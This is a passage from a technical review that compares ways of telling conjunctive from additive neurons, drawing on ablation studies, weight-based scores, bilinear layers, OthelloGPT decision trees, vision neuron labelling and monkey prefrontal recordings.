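Noising therefore detects AND and addition, and denoising detects OR and addition. Chen and colleagues classify a connection as part of an AND if only noising detects it, an OR if only denoising does, and an "adder" if both do. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies the same rule. The rule needs a threshold for how large an effect must be to count, and Chen and colleagues warn that mismatched thresholds for the two interventions can make an adder look like an AND or an OR. Thresholds are unnecessary for a single neuron, because the last row is the interaction contrast. For example, the soft AND gate ReLU(A + B − 0.5) falls by 1 when A is removed and rises by 0.5 when A is added,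 so both interventions would probably detect it and it would be classified as an adder, even though its contrast is 0.5 and an adder's is 0.

The replacement value also affects the result. The Google DeepMind team found a neuron that was more active for baseball players than for other athletes. On baseball players, replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss (a measure of prediction error) from 0.167 to 0.284, while replacing it with zero raised the loss to 0.559. Zero may be far from the neuron's usual range, so part of the larger effect may come from putting the model into an unusual state. Subtracting dA or c can have the same problem, so it is worth checking that the changed x resembles values that occur on real inputs.

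A neuron can also supply one of the features in a conjunction that later neurons compute. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) studied a neuron that is active on German text. Removing this neuron from the fully trained model made it much worse at predicting common German three-token sequences. The paper traced this effect to later neurons, which combine the German signal with specific tokens. Early in training, the model could already predict many of these sequences, but removing the neuron at that stage made almost no difference.

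### What weights can show

Two features can interact only if their signals meet at a nonlinear unit. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, used this fact to rank interactions without testing every combination of features on data. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, they take an average of the features' absolute weights that is zero if any weight is zero, such as the minimum. They multiply this average by an upper limit on the neuron's influence on the output, computed from the weights of later layers, and add up the results across neurons.

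The score leaves out the bias, so the adding neuron ReLU(A + B) and the AND gate ReLU(A + B − 1) would get the same score if their influence on the output were equal. Tsang and colleagues warn that a network can use shared neurons to represent main effects, which creates spurious interactions. They reduce this problem by training the network together with a separate small network for each feature, which is not possible for a network that is already trained.

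In a gated neuron, the two weighted sums give more information. Gerstner and Schütze write the activation as Swish(gate) × input, where Swish(z) is z divided by 1 + e^(−z). *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes that Swish is approximately linear for large positive values, and found that suppressing this region in trained models made them perform worse. In this region, the neuron nearly multiplies its two sums. Suppose the gate is a0 + a1A + a2B and the input is c0 + c1A + c2B, with binary features. The contrast of their product is

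a1c2 + a2c1.

If only A affects the gate and only B affects the input, with weights of 1, the contrast is 1. The formula is less accurate when the gate changes sign. If the gate is −5 without A and 5 with A, and the input equals B, the formula gives 10. The actual contrast is 5, because Swish reduces the gate value of −5 almost to zero.

The signs matter too. Gerstner and Schütze point out that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation, which subtracts its output from the residual stream instead of adding it. Swish is slightly negative for negative gates, so the activation is positive when both sums are negative. In an invented neuron with a gate of 2A − 1 and an input of 2B − 1, the activations are 0.27 with neither feature, −0.73 with only A, −0.27 with only B and 0.73 with both. The contrast is 2, but much of it comes from the negative responses to single features.

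Bilinear layers leave out Swish and multiply the two sums, which makes the formula exact. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the interactions between all pairs of inputs into a matrix for each output. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the contrast between two directions in a bilinear layer doesn't depend on the rest of the input, unlike in a ReLU neuron.

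Pearce and colleagues simplify each matrix by finding its eigenvectors, directions whose contributions to the output are just squares multiplied by constants. An AND needs two of them, since

AB = ((A + B)/2)² − ((A − B)/2)².

When only one feature is present, both squares are 1/4 and cancel. When both features are present, the first square is 1 and the second is 0. This pattern appeared in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature was active on negations such as "not" and made positive words more likely. Its strongest interactions were between input features for negation and input features for negative words, and neither kind had much effect alone. The matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative eigenvalue, −0.66. Predictions from the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation.

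Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. Across three models, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most output features, but only on inputs where the feature was active. Inputs with only one of the conjunction's features matter just as much, because the output should be inactive on them. The method also requires a model with bilinear layers, which are less common than SwiGLU layers but perform only slightly worse, according to Pearce and colleagues.

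*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a measure of feature interactions in ordinary ReLU layers. A crosscoder is a network trained to describe the internal state of several layers at once as a sum of a few learned features. On each input, the dominant feature is the one that contributes most to a neuron's pre-activation. Any other feature's interaction with it is the size of that feature's contribution multiplied by the size of the neuron's output weights and divided by a constant. In standard crosscoders for a small language model, the dominant feature accounted for only 30% of the total contributions on average. Penalising interactions during crosscoder training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the model's state. The penalty changes the crosscoder's features but not the language model.

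This measure does not distinguish conjunction from addition. It is derived from an upper bound on the error from ignoring all but the dominant feature, and this error also occurs when a neuron adds two features. For ReLU(A + B) with both features present, one counts as dominant and the other gets a positive interaction score, although the interaction contrast is zero. The paper compares its measure with Shapley–Taylor indices, which test for non-additivity by averaging interaction contrasts over many combinations of the other features. Removing features according to either measure had similar effects on the model, but the indices take far longer to compute. The paper gives an explicit formula only for MLP layers, and its experiments used relatively small models.

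For an ungated neuron, a researcher can combine the weights with real inputs to get the contrast itself. Let z be the pre-activation on an input with both features, and let a and b be the two features' contributions to it. The contrast on that input is

g(z) − g(z − a) − g(z − b) + g(z − a − b).

With ReLU and contributions of 1 each, the contrast is 1 if z is 1, 0.5 if z is 1.5, and 0 if z is 3.5. The weights are the same in all three cases, but the other features in the input change how far the neuron is from its threshold. Averaging the contrast over held-out texts that contain both features shows how much the activation function adds to the joint response. This average does not include any conjunction that earlier layers have computed, because that is already part of z.

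## What such comparisons have found in artificial networks and brains

The board game Othello is a good place to look for conjunctions because its main rule combines two conditions. A player may place a tile on a square only if the square is empty and a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's tiles connects it to one of the player's own tiles. The move then flips the opponent's tiles in that line. OthelloGPT, the network that Singh and colleagues studied, learned to predict legal moves from sequences of random legal moves, without a description of the rules. More than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

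### Trees and weighted sums on the Othello board

Singh and colleagues described each position with 320 yes-or-no features. For each of the 64 squares, three features record whether it is empty, holds the current player's tile ("mine") or holds the opponent's ("theirs"). Another 64 features record the last move, and 64 more record which tiles it flipped. For each neuron, they fitted a tree of the kind described earlier, with up to four successive splits, to positions from 6,000 games. In layer 5, the trees had an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%.

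Singh and colleagues do not state which games they used to compute R², so these may be scores on the fitting data. Even so, overfitting probably contributes little to them. A tree of this depth has at most 15 splits, and splitting on the best of 320 useless features would reduce the squared error by about 10 times the residual variance. Even if each game carried only as much information as one independent example, 15 such splits would remove 150/6,000, or 2.5%, of the unexplained variance. In an appendix, they used a test set of 500 games for trees that predict only whether a neuron is active. Those trees were twice as deep, and training on more than 6,000 games hardly improved their performance.

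The trees' advantage over the lasso on the same features suggests interactions because all the features are binary. A weighted sum of binary features can represent any additive response exactly, so a curved response to one feature cannot be mistaken for an interaction. Suppose a neuron is active only when one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal is theirs and the one after that is mine. If each condition holds in a third of positions, independently of the others, the best weighted sum explains 23% of the variance, while a tree with three splits explains all of it.

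However, the lasso penalty can exaggerate the gap. Suppose a neuron adds four independent features, each with a frequency of 0.5. A tree with four successive splits can separate all 16 combinations, so its R² is 1. If the penalty shrinks every weight by 40%, the lasso leaves 0.4², or 16%, of the variance unexplained, and its R² is 0.84. The tree scores higher even though the features do not interact. Refitting the weighted sum without a penalty would bring its R² back to 1. The depth limit has the opposite effect if the neuron adds ten such features. The tree can then explain at most 40% of the variance, while a lasso with the same penalty still explains 84%. Since the paper does not give the strength of the penalty, readers cannot tell from the published scores how much of the gap comes from interactions.

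The choice of features can also hide conjunctions. Whether a move flips a tile depends on the move and on the line of tiles next to it, so each of the 64 flip features is a conjunction. A neuron that detects one of these flips is additive in this list of features, so the lasso can fit it as well as a tree can.

### From trees to rules

Singh and colleagues turned each tree into a logical rule. They divided its final groups into active and inactive, using the cut-off that minimises the variance within the two classes. They then joined the conditions along each path to an active group with AND, and joined the paths with OR.

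This cut-off can turn the same neuron's sum into either kind of rule, depending on how common the features are. Suppose a neuron adds two independent features, A and B, and the cut-off takes into account how common each activation is. If each feature is present in 90% of positions, the best cut-off separates an activation of 2 from activations of 0 and 1, so the rule is "A and B". If each is present in 10%, the best cut-off separates 0 from 1 and 2, so the rule is "A or B".

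Singh and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these neurons. For each of the 60 squares that a player can move to, they chose two lines of three squares, one diagonal and one in a row or column, each of which makes the move legal. They zeroed the neurons whose rules matched one line and measured the change in the network's probability for the move.

| Effect of removing the neurons | Matching line present | Only the other line present |
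|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| The same, without the 12 squares around the centre | 7.7% | 0.76% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own line than for the other one. But a neuron that only added the contributions of the three squares would also be most active on its complete line, so removing it would have the largest effect there too. Distinguishing such a neuron from a conjunction detector requires its activations on incomplete lines, where only one or two of the conditions hold. Even those activations would not show whether the neuron computes the conjunction or receives it from an earlier layer, as many neurons did in the athlete-name study.

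Singh and colleagues tested the descriptions more broadly by substituting trees for all neurons with an R² above 0.7 in several layers at once. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced the same neurons with their average activations. The trees therefore capture much of what later layers use. A good additive approximation might also have preserved accuracy, but Singh and colleagues did not try substituting the lasso predictions.

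### Two earlier tests on the same network

An earlier project that shared two researchers with Singh and colleagues' study treated neurons as classifiers for the lines that make a move legal. It counted a neuron as active when its activation exceeded a threshold, and scored it with F1, which is high only if the neuron is active in nearly all positions with one of its lines and in few others. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons had an F1 above 0.99. If the threshold is close to zero, these scores are good evidence that the neurons detect conjunctions, because a neuron that responded to incomplete lines would often be active in the wrong positions. With a higher threshold, a neuron that only adds the features' contributions could also score this high.

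The project also found a neuron in layer 1 that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied. It helps to mark those squares as the opponent's from the next player's point of view. The neuron makes mistakes because it responds to occupied squares whichever player's tiles they hold. Testing the move together with "B4 is theirs", as the rules of the game suggest, would therefore mean testing a slightly wrong pair of features.

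Another researcher tried and failed to explain how the network flips tiles. Each proposed rule specified a tile, a direction and the number of tiles to flip. The researcher assigned a neuron to a rule if its mean activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied than when it did not. The researcher then replaced all other neurons in a layer with their average activations and checked whether the network's internal record of flipped tiles still changed correctly. This worked no better than replacing every neuron, except in later layers, where many neurons were left unreplaced.

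A difference in mean activation is a poor test for a conjunction, because additive neurons also pass it. Suppose a rule has three independent conditions, each true in a third of positions, and a neuron adds 0.1 to its activation for each. Its mean activation is 0.3 when all three hold and 0.09 otherwise, so the difference of 0.21 is above the threshold even though the neuron has no interaction. A neuron that responds to only one of the conditions also passes if it adds 0.25 or more. The assigned neurons may therefore have included many that do not detect the rule, so the failure is only weak evidence against neurons that do. The researcher also considered the criterion too loose, and suggested going back to a single tile to see where the explanation fails.

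### When a better model does not help

A tree may predict a neuron poorly because it is too simple for the interaction or because the list of features lacks something the neuron responds to. The thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* separated these explanations by comparing single trees with random forests, which average the predictions of many trees. The single tree was too simple if only the forest predicts well, but the features are probably inadequate if both fail.

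The thesis used a network trained on a 6 × 6 board. It tested sparse features, which a second network learns so that only a few are active at a time, rather than neurons. A single tree fully explained more than 70% of them, while 13–20% had no adequate description in terms of the yes-or-no game features, so missing game features were a bigger problem than the simplicity of the trees. In layer 0, 58.1% of the features that stand in for neurons reached an F1 above 0.99, but only 1.8% did in layer 5, so "fully explained" must be a looser standard than that. The comparison does not separate addition from conjunction, since a single tree can fit a sum of a few binary features perfectly. It does show that a low score for an interaction model can be a reason to look for new features before adding triples and larger products.

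### Vision neurons as formulas and as sums

Researchers who label vision neurons have used both logical and additive descriptions. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical combinations of concepts, such as "cat or dog", that match the images on which a neuron is active. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, used weighted sums instead. They might describe a neuron as one weight times the probability that the image shows a dog, plus another weight times the probability that it shows a pet. They prefer sums because a logical formula requires treating each activation as on or off, which loses information, and because sums are much faster to search for. They did not compare the two methods' scores.

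For "cat or dog", a logical formula and a sum differ little if few images contain both animals, because OR equals A + B − AB and the AB term is zero unless both are present. The two kinds of description differ most for AND, where the cut-off for "on" matters again. According to Oikarinen and Weng, Rosa and colleagues (2023) divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and found a separate formula for each. A neuron that adds A and B could then have the formula "A or B, but not both" in a middle range and "A and B" in the highest range, with each formula correct for its range even though together they describe a sum.

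Oikarinen and Weng's scoring is a good example of held-out validation. They fitted the weights on 70% of the images and added a concept only if it raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02 on another 10%. They computed the final scores on the remaining 20%, using a different image-recognition model to judge which concepts were present. For neurons near the output of ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the average correlation was 0.38 with about five concepts per neuron. The best earlier method they tested, which gives each neuron a single description, scored 0.19.

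A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to an R² of at most 0.14, so most of the variance remains unexplained. Interactions, missing concepts, or errors in judging which concepts an image contains might each account for some of it. Adding products of concept pairs to the regression would test for interactions with little overfitting. Five concepts have ten pairs, and with 35,000 images for fitting, ten useless products would reduce the unexplained variance by only about 0.03%.

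One neuron activates most strongly on images of snow and skiing, and less strongly on dogs and similar animals. To test whether it adds its responses to snow and dogs, a researcher would compare photographs of dogs in snow with photographs of dogs elsewhere, snow without dogs, and neither. Oikarinen and Weng also made a version of their method that uses the dataset's own labels, but it would not work for this test. Each photograph has one class label, plus the broader categories that contain the class. Two classes never occur together, and a class never occurs without its broader category, so one of the four groups is nearly always empty. The version that uses a model to evaluate thousands of concepts separately does not have this problem.

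### Why a brain might use conjunctions

Neuroscientists call interactions in a cell's responses nonlinear mixed selectivity, and those who study it often cite *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti and colleagues, 2013) for the idea that it helps the prefrontal cortex with complex tasks. One explanation is that it lets a later cell pick out a combination of variables with a weighted sum. For example, no weighted sum of A and B separates "exactly one" (XOR) from "both or neither", but A + B − 2AB does, so a cell that responds to the conjunction AB makes this separation possible.

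Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, give another reason, resistance to noise. Suppose the shapes are square or triangular and red or blue. A population without conjunctions needs four cells, one each for square, triangle, red and blue, and every shape activates two of them. A population with only conjunctions also needs four cells, one for each combination, and every shape activates one. Changing the colour switches one cell off and another on in both populations, so the patterns for the two colours are as far apart in one population as in the other. But the conjunctive population uses half as much activity. If it used as much as the other, its patterns would be √2 times as far apart, and noise would be less likely to turn one into another.

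In general, for K features and cells that each respond to a combination of O of them, the squared distance between the most similar patterns, divided by the squared activity summed over cells, is

2O/K.

Larger combinations therefore protect better against noise, but they need more cells. Covering two features that each take ten values requires 20 single-feature cells or 100 conjunctive cells.

Conjunctions may also help the brain keep track of which property belongs to which object. In their work on monkeys choosing between offers of juice, Johnston and colleagues consider a population whose response to two offers is the sum of its responses to each. Suppose an offer is worth 3 or 1, and a cell's response is the value plus 1 if the offer is on the left. A high offer on the left and a low one on the right give 4 + 1 = 5, and the reverse gives 2 + 3 = 5. The two arrangements produce the same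 response, and this remains true for any number of cells that add the effects of value and position. If another cell doubles the value of offers on the left, the totals are 6 + 1 = 7 and 2 + 3 = 5. The difference of 2 is that cell's interaction contrast.

### Value and position in 929 neurons

Johnston and colleagues recorded 929 neurons in five reward-related brain regions while monkeys saw two offers in turn, one on each side of a screen. Each offer had a random probability of paying out and one of two amounts of juice. For every neuron, they compared a noise-only model, an additive model of value and side, and a model with an interaction. They fitted the additive and interaction models with both a straight line and a flexible curve for value, so that the additive model could account for a curved response to value. The side and value of each offer were random, which prevents the kind of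 correlation between features that let the additive model absorb an interaction in the hippocampal recordings.

They estimated how well each model would predict a trial left out of the fitting, then found the weighted mixture of models that predicted such trials best. The interaction model was best for 10% to 19% of the neurons, depending on the region, and for about 13% overall.

That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often an additive neuron would give the same result. If two least-squares models differ by one useless term, the larger one scores better in leave-one-out validation whenever the term's estimated coefficient is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance for about 16% of additive neurons. The rate will differ for Johnston and colleagues' mixture of several Bayesian models, but 10% to 19% is not clearly more than chance would produce.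 Running their procedure on simulated additive neurons would show how often chance produces this result.

The evidence from whole populations is stronger. If every neuron is additive, each neuron's response to value has the same slope on the left and on the right, so the two lists of slopes should match apart from noise. Johnston and colleagues estimated the highest correlation that noise would allow by resampling trials from one side and correlating the resulting slopes. In all five regions, the correlation between the left and right slopes was significantly below this maximum. The estimated maximum may be too high, because resamples of the same trials share some of their noise, while the left and right slopes come from different trials.

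Another of their analyses avoids this problem. They divided offers into high and low value, which gave four combinations of value and side, and measured how far the population's responses departed from additivity. The measure averages zero when there is no real departure. It was significantly above zero in every region except the ventral striatum. When they replaced side (left or right) with order (first or second), no region showed a significant departure. The method therefore does not yield an interaction in every case, and most of these regions probably contain neurons in which value and side interact, though the number of such neurons is less certain.

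### Reward and location in the prefrontal cortex

In *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex*, Cavanagh, Towers and colleagues (2018) came to the opposite conclusion about a similar pair of variables. Two monkeys had to remember one of 24 locations on a screen and later look at it. A separate picture showed which of five amounts of reward they would get. Each cue lasted half a second and was followed by a one-second delay, and either cue could come first. The design was balanced and included every combination of location and reward.

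Many neurons in the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex responded to both variables, often switching from the first cue to the second. Cavanagh and colleagues tested for interactions with a two-way analysis of variance, which fits a separate mean for each combination of the variables and checks whether these means depart from an additive pattern by more than noise would explain. The resulting F statistic averages about 1 when there is no interaction. Its average across neurons was no higher after the cues than before the trial, when the monkeys had seen neither cue.

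Neurons that responded more strongly to location also tended to respond more strongly to reward. The correlation was 0.18 when location came first and 0.31 when reward came first. Cavanagh and colleagues concluded that most neurons with mixed responses add the two variables.

The lack of held-out data is not a serious weakness here. Unlike a gain in R², the F statistic already accounts for the number of interaction terms, and the period before the trial provides a control in which no interaction is possible. It matters more whether the test could have detected interactions as common as those in the study of value and position.

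### How much each test could detect

If the analysis of variance used eight groups of locations, as Cavanagh and colleagues' other analyses did, its interaction test had 7 × 4 = 28 coefficients. Suppose 13% of neurons had an interaction that a single well-chosen contrast would put three standard errors from zero. The test spreads this effect over 28 coefficients, so the F statistic of such a neuron would average 1.32 instead of 1. The average across all 139 ventrolateral neurons would rise by only 0.04, less than two standard errors, so the test could easily miss these neurons.

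Leave-one-out scoring with one interaction coefficient would favour the interaction model for about 94% of the same neurons, but also for about 16% of additive ones. The two studies' results are therefore compatible, even without considering the differences in brain region and task. In one task, value and position belonged to the same offer, so a monkey had to connect them to choose well. In the other, the monkey needed only the location to respond correctly, and the reward did not depend on where it had to look.

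The next table gives each test's main weakness in both directions.

| Test | How an additive neuron could pass | What conjunction it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tree compared with lasso (Singh and colleagues) | A strong penalty weakens the lasso | One that needs more than four splits, or that a flip feature already contains |
| Difference in mean activation when a flipping rule applies | Adding the rule's conditions is enough | One whose joint response is below the cut-off |
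| Two-way analysis of variance (Cavanagh and colleagues) | By chance, at the chosen error rate | One confined to a few of many combinations |
| Leave-one-out comparison (Johnston and colleagues) | By chance, perhaps about one time in six | One too small to improve predictions |

Researchers could run a sharper test on the brain recordings by choosing one contrast in advance, such as how much larger the difference between high and low reward is at a neuron's preferred location than elsewhere. They would find the preferred location on half of the trials and measure the contrast on the other half. The equivalent test for the Othello network would measure a neuron's activation on new games in which all, some or none of its rule's conditions on the named squares hold.
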